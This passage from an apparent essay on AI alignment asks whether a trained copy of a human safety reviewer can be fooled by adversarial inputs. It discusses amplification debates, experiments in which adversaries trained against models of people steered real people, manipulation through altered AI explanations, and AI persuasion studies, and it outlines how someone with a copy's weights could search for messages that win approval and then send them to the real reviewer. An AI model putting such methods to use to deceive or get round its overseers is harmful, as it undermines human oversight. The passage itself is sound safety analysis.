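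Training can't directly strengthen a habit that never appears, although it may produce one as a side effect of learning something similar. A flaw is therefore much more likely to be exploited if ordinary-sounding prose can trigger it, and may remain unused if only a very strange message would.

Evan Hubinger, whose overview of safety proposals came up earlier, agreed with Dai that the concern was real but expected the most worrying attacks to come from the model, because he thought the training process would be much less intelligent. Dai answered that a simple process with far more computing power could optimise harder than the model. It would take longer to develop each attack, but with enough computing power it would eventually find them all. He added that future training methods might also be smarter, and that amplification is supposed to take advantage of such advances.

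Hubinger accepted that a simple process might out-search the model, but expected it to work slowly and continuously. An amplified version of some earlier model could then always inspect the current one, and developers who found an attack developing could retrain from just before that point. Dai was less sure, because people can sometimes see where a series of improvements is heading and jump straight there, and a future training method might do the same.

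Hubinger and Dai turned out to have been picturing different kinds of training. Hubinger wanted the model to learn its answers by imitation, with a separate training signal to make it transparent to the overseer. Dai thought Christiano and Ought planned to use reinforcement learning for the answers too. He was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version, and Hubinger mostly agreed that the reinforcement learning version was harder. FAR AI's ratings of incentive also differ between imitation and reinforcement learning.

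Dai seems right that a searcher does not have to be more capable than its target. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. The researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games. But they were trying to beat KataGo, whereas the laboratory's training process would come across a weakness only where exploiting it raised the score.

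The example of the sombre paragraph weakens Hubinger's hope for gradual change. The paragraph would still appear in fewer than 1% of proposals after 13 rounds, but in half of them after 20. The overseer would also need to recognise it as a problem. A group of copies inspecting the AI might find the paragraph as reassuring as a single copy does, unless they compared how often it appeared in approved and rejected proposals.

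The laboratory can end up selecting models for their ability to satisfy the copy even if no AI trains on the copy's scores. Suppose it asks the copy only to inspect finished models, but abandons those the copy dislikes and changes the training settings before trying again. After 64 models, the laboratory has in effect applied up to six bits of selection for satisfying the copy. Researchers overfit to a test set in much the same way when they keep adjusting a program until it does well on the test.

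The amount of pressure towards bad inputs depends on what the laboratory does when the copy disapproves. The pressure is strongest if the copy's verdict is part of the training objective, weaker if the laboratory adjusts the settings until the copy approves, and weaker still if it works out what went wrong before changing the training. The objection is correct that nobody in these cases is looking for a bad input, but the pressure still makes one more likely.

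### Copies that question one another

The objection is stronger when the copies work only with each other. In repeated amplification, a copy wants a useful answer, so it has good reason to avoid asking questions that would make another copy fail. FAR AI therefore rates the incentive to cause such failures as low. The ability to cause them is high because each copy knows a lot about its own weaknesses, which the others share. If one part of the tree receives a bad input, its answer could spread the problem to the rest.

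Udell thought the copies might also come across bad inputs in their research, particularly if they used powerful automated searches. In his example, a copy asks a theorem prover to check a formal model for unexpected consequences, and the program returns a valid proof that something terrible will happen to her unless she acts in a certain way. Udell acknowledged that nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, but he thought one might exist. A copy that gave in to such an argument could become an adversary within the tree, slanting its answers to influence the copies above it.

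Such a copy could spread the argument over several answers. Another commenter on Udell's work pointed out that a short reply might only have to prompt the next question, whose answer could continue the persuasion.

Another reply to Udell questioned the comparison with adversarial examples, inputs found or altered to make a model fail. The commenter argued that these are almost impossible to eliminate but probably won't turn up unless a powerful adversary looks for them. He thought a better comparison for HCH was attractors, patterns that a system tends to return to after a small disturbance. If a message departs slightly from the pattern, a person's natural reaction produces a message that departs less.

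A display of flashing lights that made each viewer pass it on exactly would be a poor attractor, because one mistake in copying it could break the effect. Strong attractors would look more like exaggerated ordinary human nature. Udell had been thinking of inputs like the flashing lights, and said the reply had changed his mind significantly.

Urgency might be such a pattern. Suppose that a copy that receives a calm question writes its own subquestions in an urgent tone 2% of the time. A copy that receives an urgent question keeps up the urgency 95% of the time and calms down the other 5%. Starting from a calm question, about 15% of the questions ten levels down the tree will be urgent. If $a$ is the chance of becoming urgent and $b$ the chance of calming down, the share in a very deep tree approaches

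$$\frac{a}{a+b}=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.05}\approx 29\%.$$

Nobody has searched for a manipulative input in this case, and none of the messages has to be strange. The researcher's record might not reveal the problem either, because her colleagues have different temperaments and would break the chain of messages. If urgency makes her copies less careful, the group will be worse at reviewing proposals than she is, and distillation will train the next model on the group's answers.

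The same commenter thought attractors would be easier to remove than adversarial examples, since a change to the system can eliminate them. For instance, the laboratory could instruct the copies to restate every question in neutral language before answering it. If this raised the chance of calming down from 5% to 20%, the long-run share of urgent questions would fall from 29% to about 9%. Such a change works against a habit because the habit does not adapt to it, whereas an engineer or an AI in training can start a new search against the revised system.

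## Experiments that searched a model of human behaviour and tried the result on people

Someone who finds a message that sways the copy can also send it to the researcher. The engineer might do this if the laboratory still asks the researcher to confirm the copy's most important approvals. He would test messages only on the copy, then send her the one that worked best, so she would see no failed attempts that might make her suspicious.

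His plan works only if the attack transfers, meaning that an input found against a copy also works on a person. Transfer also matters for judging the copy. If attacks often transfer, some of the copy's bad inputs exploit human weaknesses that a more faithful copy would share, but if they fail on people, the search may have found only flaws in the model. Several research groups have tested transfer, though with much simpler copies and tasks than the laboratory's.

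### Copy, adversary and person

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a model to imitate people on each of three tasks, using records of people doing the task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the model, and tested the adversary on new people.

The copy was a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next. On each trial it received the player's last action, the reward that followed and whatever the player now saw on the screen. It then gave a probability to each possible next action. If person $n$ chose action $a^n_t$ on trial $t$, and the network had given that action probability $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$, training made the following sum as small as possible by adjusting the network's parameters $\Theta$:

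$$L(\Theta)=-\sum_n\sum_t\log\pi^n_t(a^n_t).$$

The sum is small when the network gives high probabilities to what people actually did. Because the network was trained on hundreds of people at once, it imitated players in general rather than any particular person.

Psychologists more often model such choices with Q-learning, in which a learner estimates how much reward each action brings and raises that estimate after a reward. An earlier paper, *Models that learn how humans learn* (Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019), compared Q-learning with a recurrent network on the choices of 101 people who pressed one of two buttons to earn chocolates or crackers. The healthy participants were less likely to press the same button again right after a reward, whereas standard Q-learning makes a repeat more likely. The recurrent network reproduced the human pattern and predicted the choices of people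 outside its training data better than Q-learning did.

Once they had a copy, Dezfouli and colleagues froze its parameters and trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the copy behaved as they wanted. They considered training the adversary on people directly, but it needed too many attempts and people respond too slowly. For the first task, they chose among 162 versions of the adversary by running each one 2,000 times against the copy, a total of 324,000 simulated sessions of 100 choices each. They then tried the best version on 157 people.

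In two of the tasks, the copy was also used during the test. It updated its summary of each person's history with their real actions, and the adversary used this summary to decide what to do next.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | Its aim | People tested | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which squares would pay on each trial, with exactly 25 rewards for each square | Get people to choose one particular square | 157 | They chose it 70% of the time | 50%, the rate that equal rewards would suggest |
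| Pressing a key for common signals and holding back for rare ones | The order of 350 signals, of which 90% were common | Cause as many mistakes as possible | 139 | 11.7 mistakes per person | 9.5 with the signals in random order |
| Investing money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | Earn as much as possible | 209 | The adversary earned more | A partner that repaid at random, and the fair adversary below |
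| The same investment task | How much the partner paid back | Make the two players' total earnings equal | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller | A partner that repaid at random, and the greedy adversary above |

All four differences were statistically significant ($p<0.001$).

### How the adversaries steered people

In the first task, people saw a smiley face and earned a cent whenever the square they chose had a reward on that trial. The adversary had to give both squares the same number of rewards. It first rewarded the target square repeatedly. Once the copy predicted that the person would stay there, the adversary used up many of the other square's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. It also rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later without changing people's choices much, and more often again if they strayed. Some players tended to try the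 other square once and go back after finding nothing. With a simulated player of this kind, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it.

The 50% baseline is theoretical, since no group of people in this experiment played with an ordinary schedule of rewards. The same adversary achieved 76.4% against the copy, which is 26.4 percentage points from an even split. It moved people 20 points, so about three quarters of the effect transferred.

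Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that part of the gap between the copy and people may arise because the people they tested differed from those the copy had learned from. The search could also contribute, since it favours situations where the copy is easier to steer than a person. The adversary may also push the copy into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions are poor. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit this problem. They also proposed that an experimenter whose attack fails on people could add the new results to the training data, retrain the copy and search again. An attacker could do the same after a failed approach to the researcher, using her response to improve his copy of her.

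The adversary for the second task chose the order of the signals using only the trial number and a count of the signals so far, without seeing how anyone responded. People make more mistakes late in the session, so it moved the rare signals towards the end. It still spread them out, probably because a dense cluster would have kept people alert. This caused about two extra mistakes in 350 signals, among people who made fewer than 32 in total. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. The effect is small, but an attack like this is easy to reuse because it doesn't need to be adapted to each person.

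The investment task comes closest to the engineer's six-step plan. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and decided how much to send to the partner. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the partner returned some, all or none of it. The greedy adversary started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested only about a fifth of the money early on, it sometimes repaid 75% to encourage them. These early repayments cost the adversary money and paid off only several rounds later. It learned this strategy from its earnings against the copy, without anyone programming it to win trust first.

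The fair adversary also won people's trust with high early repayments. When a person later invested 10 units, it typically returned about 30% of the resulting 30, leaving each player with roughly 20 units. The same method can therefore steer people towards an outcome they might well approve of. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the copy.

### How closely an attack fits the copy

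An adversary might succeed on people only because it found a trick that works on any learner. To test this, Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary for the two-squares task against a copy of simulated players that used Q-learning. They then swapped the two adversaries. No people took part in this test.

| Adversary trained against | Choice of target square by the copy of people | Choice of target square by the copy of Q-learners |
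|---|---|---|
| The copy of people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| The copy of Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect against the copy it had not trained on, although both stayed above 50%. Steering people to 70% therefore probably required a copy that captured something specific about how people learn.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019), the source of the two-squares task, uses a simulation to show the effect of searching with the wrong model of the player. If a designer has to fix all the rewards in advance, there are about $6\times10^{46}$ possible schedules, and a model of the player makes it possible to search among them. A schedule optimised for the correct model steered 64% of a simulated Q-learner's choices to the target. A schedule optimised for a different model of choice steered only 53%, slightly less than the 55% from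 a simple schedule that a person might design by hand.

This creates a trade-off for the laboratory, because a copy that matches the researcher more closely is also more useful to anyone who wants to practise manipulating her.

Some attacks transfer to people even from models that were not trained to imitate people's choices. In 2018, researchers altered images to mislead computer-vision models and found that the alterations also shifted the choices of people who saw the images only briefly. Google DeepMind reported in January 2024 that altered images could shift people's choices even with unlimited viewing time. People and vision models evidently share some weaknesses in perception, but that is only weak evidence that the same bad argument would work on both a person and a language model.

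### A rule that needed no copy

People can also be steered in the two-squares task without a search against a copy. Researchers tried this in a public competition under the same constraint of 100 choices and 25 rewards for each option. The organisers paired each of 3,521 participants with one entry. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe an entry they designed by hand around the idea that people like regularity.

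Their rule placed rewards on the target option at regular intervals, which gradually grew from every choice to every fourth choice. If a participant tried the other option, the rule stopped the pattern and resumed it only when the participant had settled on the target again. It placed rewards on the other option when the participant was probably waiting to see whether the pattern would continue. Two slightly different versions led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time on average, and both beat every other entry.

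That is almost exactly the 70% that Dezfouli and colleagues achieved, although the participants were different. Their search found a real human weakness, but in this task three people with a good idea did just as well without a copy. The main advantage of the search was that the same procedure also produced adversaries for two quite different tasks, without anyone needing a new idea for each.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), who launched the competition, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that basing designs on quantitative models was the most successful method. This is hard to reconcile with a rule built on a psychological hunch winning first place, unless the two papers compare different sets of entries.

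### Explanations chosen for their effect

People make many decisions with advice from an AI system, and these resemble the researcher's decision more closely than a choice between two squares does. The system recommends an answer and may explain it by showing how much each fact about the case contributed. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether an attacker could change people's decisions by altering only the explanation.

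They used four tasks, in which people judged whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, and whether a text was toxic. For each task, they recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network $H$ to predict them. If $x$ is the case, $y^m$ the AI's recommendation and $\hat y$ the decision the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a new explanation $e'$ that solves

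$$\min_{e'}\ \ell\bigl(H(x,y^m,e'),\hat y\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_i e'_i\Bigr)=y^m.$$

$\ell$ measures how far the predicted human decision is from the one he wants. The condition on the right requires the scores in the explanation to add up in favour of the AI's recommendation, so that the explanation doesn't visibly contradict it. The search started from random scores and followed the network's gradients for up to 100 steps. It didn't need access to the AI system that made the recommendations.

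Li and Yin aimed to make people's decisions unfair. In the income task, for example, the altered explanations pushed people towards "over \$50,000" for men and "under \$50,000" for women. Between 65 and 92 new participants per task saw these explanations, and others saw explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. One measure of unfairness compared how often people wrongly said yes about each group, and the other compared how often they wrongly said no.

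Wrong yes answers became significantly more unequal in the income and reoffending tasks, and the effect in the toxicity task was borderline. In the task about biased text, wrong no answers became significantly more unequal. The attack transferred to people in at least three of the four tasks, but each of those results concerns only one of the two measures. They support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that these explanations "easily" influence people.

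Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. They had probably never seen the ordinary explanation of the same case, so they had little to compare the altered one with.

The model of human decisions did not have to be very accurate. For biased text, it correctly predicted only 65% of the decisions in data it had not trained on, yet the attack still had a significant effect. In the two-squares simulations, an inaccurate model ruined the attack. This may be because, with biased text, the attacker only needed to know roughly which facts sway people in a single decision, while a schedule of 100 rewards depends on predicting how a person will react to each one.

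The same search could also help people. Li and Yin combined each person's own judgement with the AI's recommendation to work out which answer was more likely to be right, then altered the explanations to steer people towards it. People's accuracy rose significantly in three tasks. It didn't change significantly in the toxicity task, where they already answered more than 80% of cases correctly. A laboratory that recorded how its reviewers respond to explanations could use the data to help them, but anyone who obtained the records could use them for an attack.

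### Choosing when to attack

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could undermine people's trust in a good adviser. Participants identified birds in photographs with help from an AI system that was right 96% of the time. The attacker altered some photographs so that the system gave a wrong answer.

To choose which photographs to alter, the researchers first asked 179 people to identify birds without help. They then trained a model to predict which photographs people would feel confident about, using agreement between people as a stand-in for confidence. In the main experiment, 225 other people each worked through 16 photographs, five of which the attacker had altered. Some participants saw the AI fail on randomly chosen photographs, and others saw it fail on ones the model predicted people would feel confident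 about. Participants then identified ten more birds with a system that made no mistakes.

People who had seen the AI fail on the easier birds followed its advice less often afterwards ($p=0.031$). But the timing of the attacks explained only about 2% of the variation between participants. The difference in reported trust was borderline, and timing didn't significantly affect how often people switched from their own first answer to the AI's.

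Lu and colleagues also developed a more ambitious attack that estimates a person's current trust from each decision to accept or reject the advice. It then weighs the likely benefit of another attack against its drawbacks, such as the risk of discovery, looking up to two decisions ahead. When these drawbacks were moderate, the method did better than always attacking, never attacking, attacking at random or attacking whenever the person was likely to feel confident. However, they tested it only on simulated people, so the results don't establish whether it would work on real people. One simulated group followed a model of trust learned from the participants in the bird experiment, so the attack did succeed against an approximate copy of those participants.

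### Messages that persuade simulated listeners

The laboratory's copy reads and writes ordinary language, so an attacker would have to search through possible messages, which vastly outnumber reward schedules. Researchers have begun to train persuasive programs in a similar way, with a language model as the listener. In *ToMAP* (2025), the persuader's reward depends on how far the listener's agreement with a claim moves after each exchange. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) measures changes in the listener's beliefs from its logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. After every turn, the program produces the listener's visible reply and then probes its internal state.

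Someone with the copy's weights could measure its beliefs in the same way. He could then see which step of his plan had failed, even if the laboratory made the copy stop giving reasons. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) uses both conversations with 171 people and a simulated listener whose beliefs are explicit from the start. At each turn, the simulator splits the persuader's message into small parts, updates the listener's beliefs and then writes a reply.

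However, success against a simulated listener may not carry over to people. *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested three persuasion methods on simulated residents and on people. In the task, an operator at an emergency control centre had to persuade residents to leave before a wildfire reached their town. The first method used a language model without special preparation, and the second gave the model examples from earlier conversations. The third, DiPS, chose a style of persuasion at each turn, such as sympathetic or firm, based on which styles had led to evacuation in recorded conversations. It learned from these records and didn't search against the simulated residents, so the experiment tests whether a simulation predicts people's responses, but doesn't fully test whether what a search finds in simulation also works on people.

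| Method | Success with simulated residents | Success with people playing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 81% | 74% |
| Language model with examples | 78% | 68% |
| DiPS | 63% | 79% |

Overall success was 74% with both simulated and human residents, so the simulation looked accurate on average. But DiPS, the method that did best with people, did worst with the simulated residents, so an attacker who had used them to choose a method would have rejected it.

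Some characters showed larger reversals. Mary, a 77-year-old with a small dog, needed a van to evacuate. The simulated Mary never agreed to leave when DiPS spoke to her, but always did with the other two methods. Among the people who played her, seven out of eight agreed to leave with DiPS, compared with two out of eight with the method that used examples.

The samples are too small to show which method was best. The percentages average the success rates of nine characters, some of whom only two or three people played. By raw count, DiPS succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations with people, and the plain language model in 42. With simulated residents, the figures were 17 and 22 out of 27. Chance could easily account for differences of this size. Even so, a simulated listener can match people's average behaviour and still predict poorly which approach will work on them.

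One likely reason is that people behaved in ways the simulation didn't cover. The three methods succeeded 77% to 84% of the time when participants kept to the expected script, and 47% to 60% of the time when they made new demands or behaved unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues used these observations to give the simulated residents more realistic needs. For instance, a stranded van driver would now agree to evacuate only if the operator gave him a concrete plan for transport. In the new simulation, DiPS had the highest success rate at 92%, followed by the plain language model at 88%. But Zhang and colleagues had also improved the instructions for DiPS and haven't yet tried the new version on people, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from a better simulation.

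### From paid volunteers to a careful reviewer

The clearest successes come from narrow tasks with low stakes. In the experiments by Dezfouli and colleagues, participants received 40 cents and, in two of the tasks, about a cent for each reward or unit of money they earned. They could press one key or another, or decide how much to invest, but they couldn't ask why the rewards followed such an odd pattern or refuse to continue until a colleague had looked at it. The researcher can do both, and a bad decision would matter much more to her. But an attacker has far more freedom in writing a message than in placing 50 rewards, so it is hard to say whether attacks on her would be weaker or stronger than those in these experiments.

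None of these studies tested an attack on an expert who expected one. A warning could help her considerably if it told her what to look for. In the competition, people whom the winning rule steered strongly to one side averaged 24.6 rewards, while those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28. Someone who suspected that the designer was hiding rewards could have kept trying both options. A warning that an AI's explanation might be misleading would be harder to act on, because participants couldn't tell the altered explanations from ordinary ones.

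The laboratory could also put a warning in the copy's starting state. This might defeat a message the engineer had found using an unwarned copy, but not one he found by searching again on the warned copy. If the researcher had received the same warning, the new message would also suit her better.

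## Weaknesses copied from the person and weaknesses added by the copying

Suppose the engineer finds a message that always wins the copy's approval, but the researcher rejects it when he sends it to her. He has found a flaw in the model that she doesn't share. If she had approved it too, the copy would have picked up the flaw by imitating her well. A bad input is inherited if it would also sway the researcher were she in the same state as the copy, and added if it works only because the copy is imperfect.

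Each kind undermines a different part of the equivalence argument. An inherited bad input is consistent with a perfect copy, but it shows how little the laboratory knew about the researcher when it decided to trust her. An added bad input contradicts the premise that the copy responds to everything as she would. More faithful imitation helps only with added weaknesses, and it can cause the copy to inherit more of hers. A crude copy that saw no threats in training might ignore a threat that would frighten her, while a better copy would give in as she does.

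### Why a 99.99% match is not enough

Suppose that, borderline requests aside, the copy gives the same verdict as the researcher on 99.99% of ordinary requests. Most of its mistakes are harmless, such as rejecting a sound proposal, but in one mistake out of a hundred it approves something dangerous that she would always reject. One ordinary request in a million is then a bad input added by the copying. Suppose also that her own bad inputs, which the copy inherits, make up one request in a billion.

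An engineer who tries ordinary messages at random now needs about a million attempts on average to find one that works, instead of the billion he would need with a perfect copy. Bad inputs added by the copying outnumber those inherited from the researcher by a thousand to one, so the first message that works on the model almost certainly wouldn't work on the researcher.

A more selective search can do better still. As with the failure rate, a search with $k$ bits of selection pressure can multiply the rate of disagreement between copy and researcher by up to $2^k$. The limit stops meaning anything when

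$$2^k\times 10^{-4}\ge 1,\qquad\text{that is, when } k\ge\log_2 10^4\approx 13.3.$$

With 14 bits, a search could in principle deliver nothing but messages on which the two disagree.

The laboratory can't solve this problem by testing. To be 95% confident that dangerous disagreements are rarer than one in a billion, it would need to test about three billion ordinary requests without finding one. At 12,000 requests a year, the researcher would take 250,000 years to supply the verdicts for comparison. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of messages she ordinarily receives. A string of odd characters that no colleague would ever send doesn't count toward the average, so the copy could respond to it in any way without changing its score.

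In a critique of Christiano's plans that MIRI published in 2018, Yudkowsky asked how quickly the guarantees weaken as an imitation becomes less exact. He thought the answer depended on the kind of error. If a copy of Christiano behaved exactly like him except for being five IQ points less intelligent, Yudkowsky would still consider it fairly safe in the respect he was discussing. If its outputs were merely close to Christiano's by some numerical measure, he expected the guarantee to disappear quickly against clever adversarial changes. And if people just couldn't tell the copy from a human being, there would be no guarantee against any harm that people can't detect. An imitation could score 99.99% with any of these three kinds of error.

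He also worked out how slowly comparison with a real person exposes a rare fault. Imagine a model that predicts her faithfully except that it gives a harmful message a probability of one in a million. It has to take that probability away from the things she might really say, so each genuine response from her counts against it by a factor of only 0.999999. After seven million responses, the odds have moved by

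$$(1-10^{-6})^{7\times10^6}\approx e^{-7}\approx\frac{1}{1100}.$$

Each response in the criticised scheme took a person a day. Christiano replied that, under plausible assumptions, a better method could probably work with a small, fixed number of responses per faulty model, though he didn't describe one. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and that his approach could not rely on it.

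### How easily people are persuaded

How much the weaknesses copied from the person matter depends on how easily someone can sway that person. The best recent evidence concerns ordinary people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that first appeared in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

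Compared with the control group, people who talked to the AI systems moved about 13 points towards the position they heard. Randomly chosen members of the public moved people 4.7 points, and professional canvassers 6.9. Fifty-six elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points after researching the issues in advance and with cash prizes on offer. When 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they moved people 9.7 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

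The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they made more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to the debaters' message length and typing speed, this fell to about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false ($r=0.05$). Someone who changed her mind because of a false claim would probably not endorse the change once she learned the claim was false, so some of this persuasion would fail Christiano's test.

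In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading matters less to an engineer than to a political campaign, because the engineer needs only one approval.

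These experiments used experts only as persuaders. The people being persuaded were volunteers from an online panel who earned about £12 an hour and had no professional duty to get the answer right. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, and nobody had warned them to expect manipulation. The researcher, by contrast, applies a standard to each request and can ask for logs. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0), but that doesn't show how much well-informed people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with goals of their own could influence the people who audit them, but they didn't test any auditors.

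An average shift of 13 points is also a much weaker effect than reliably getting one particular person to make a bad decision. But the AI systems had only one conversation with each participant and no copy of that person to practise on.

### How closely language models reproduce a particular person

Yudkowsky argued that it is harder for a machine to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. A program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Similarly, a person is cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

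*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) made copies of real individuals well known. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each full transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the model chose the person's own answer 69% of the time. When participants took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers only 81% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the model's 69% divided by this 81%.

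*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the strongest available evidence on how well a model can match a specific person, but notes that it is limited to recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. It doesn't establish whether a close friend could tell the copy from the person in conversation, or whether the likeness would last.

Dividing a copy's agreement with a person by the person's own consistency can also overstate how closely the copy matches her. Suppose someone answers yes to a question nine times in ten, independently each time. Two of her answers agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, so a copy with exactly her probabilities would agree with her 82% of the time and score 100%. A copy that always says yes would agree with her 90% of the time and score 110%, even though it never gives her occasional no. A perfect score therefore does not establish distributional equivalence.

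Researchers now usually call such copies digital twins. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built them for over 2,000 people from their answers to more than 500 questions, and reported an average accuracy of 72%, which is 88% of the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy by dividing the distance between the two answers by the scale's range, and subtracting the average from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 0.83. They also measured the correlation across people, which is high if people who score higher than others have twins that do too.

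| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 75% accuracy is only two percentage points higher than the 73% a model gets with no information about the person. Adding the hundreds of personal answers improved the correlation, but it remained weak.

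Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain that a set of twins can match people on average without matching them individually. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people they represent would leave every average unchanged but remove all information about individual people. In their tests, twins reproduced average human effects but provided little information about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and richer data helped on some measures, but not reliably.

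Results vary with the questions and the data. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions the models had not seen. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.20 in the previous study. The difference in questions may explain much of the gap. Adding more information about each person helped, with diminishing returns.

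*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result for a laboratory that picks its reviewer with care. Several older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were given people's social media posts and filled in a personality questionnaire as those people. The models were most accurate for people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed close to the middle, or were accurate at one end and inaccurate at the other. A laboratory would choose a researcher because she is unusually careful, and if her copy drifts towards the average person, it loses some of that carefulness. However, years of her reviews would be much better evidence of how careful she is than a collection of posts.

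A 2026 revision of the study by Park and colleagues suggests that better models and better data help. Copies that used Claude Opus 5.5 and both the interviews and survey answers matched people's answers about 73% of the time, while people matched their own about 80% of the time. These copies also agreed more often with the person than with a simulation that knew nothing about her, while copies built from demographic facts alone did not. But on economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger, they predicted choices no better than assuming that everybody makes the average choice. In five psychology experiments, effects were typically 4.9 times as large in the copies as in people, relative to the spread of the answers, so a change of wording or circumstances that barely affects a person may affect her copy a lot.

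Few tests have looked at how a particular person will react to a particular message, which is what matters most to an attacker. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), twins predicted people's ratings of how effective they found a message. The twins got the exact rating a little over 40% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for models without personal data. The twins' agreement with people beyond chance was 0.18 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect.

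Most of these copies are general-purpose models with a description of a person in their instructions. The laboratory would train its copy on one kind of decision, which might make it match the person much more closely. A smaller model that Park and colleagues trained on the participants' own responses distorted the pattern of people's attitudes less than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but in the economic games it gave the same answer for nearly everyone. A 73% match on survey questions is still far from 99.99% on safety reviews, and even 99.99% was not enough in the earlier example.

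### Irregularities that training leaves behind

Yudkowsky doubted that higher scores would solve the problem. Developers train models by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce errors on examples. He expected the resulting model to follow the examples in most places but to have "squiggles" elsewhere, regions where its behaviour departs from what its trainers meant, often right next to inputs that look normal. He cited adversarial examples in image recognition as evidence.

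Like the pessimist in the dialogue about shoggoths, he expected trouble mainly under hard optimisation, because it produces unusual inputs, which tend to fall in these regions. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would smooth them all out. If he is right, a copy in the laboratory can agree with the researcher on every request anyone has thought to test and still approve a dangerous one because of a few peculiar word choices.

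Christiano agreed that there is no reason to expect a model to perform well on strange inputs it hasn't trained on. He proposed that if a system starts to produce such inputs, its developers add them to the training data and repeat until the errors become rare. He guessed that adversarial examples persist because getting every variation of an image right takes a larger model and more data than getting most of them right, and that with enough of both, training on attacks would probably work.

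He also thought that Yudkowsky was asking for too much precision. The copy can miss some details of human judgement as long as it avoids catastrophic mistakes, meaning ones from which nobody can recover, and it can keep a wide margin around them. A copy that turned down many sound proposals would imitate the researcher poorly but would still be safe. One commenter objected that an AI system which does something important can't treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate, simpler task, because it depends on all of the system's reasoning. The objection has some force when the copy is used as a reviewer, since the laboratory needs approvals for work that looks risky and would soon stop using a copy that refused all of it.

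Christiano's first reply assumes that training continues, but a frozen imitation is no longer trained. He acknowledged that a deployed model could perform arbitrarily badly until its developers gave it corrective data, which would come too late after a catastrophe. The laboratory also cannot train on attempts that someone makes in private with stolen weights.

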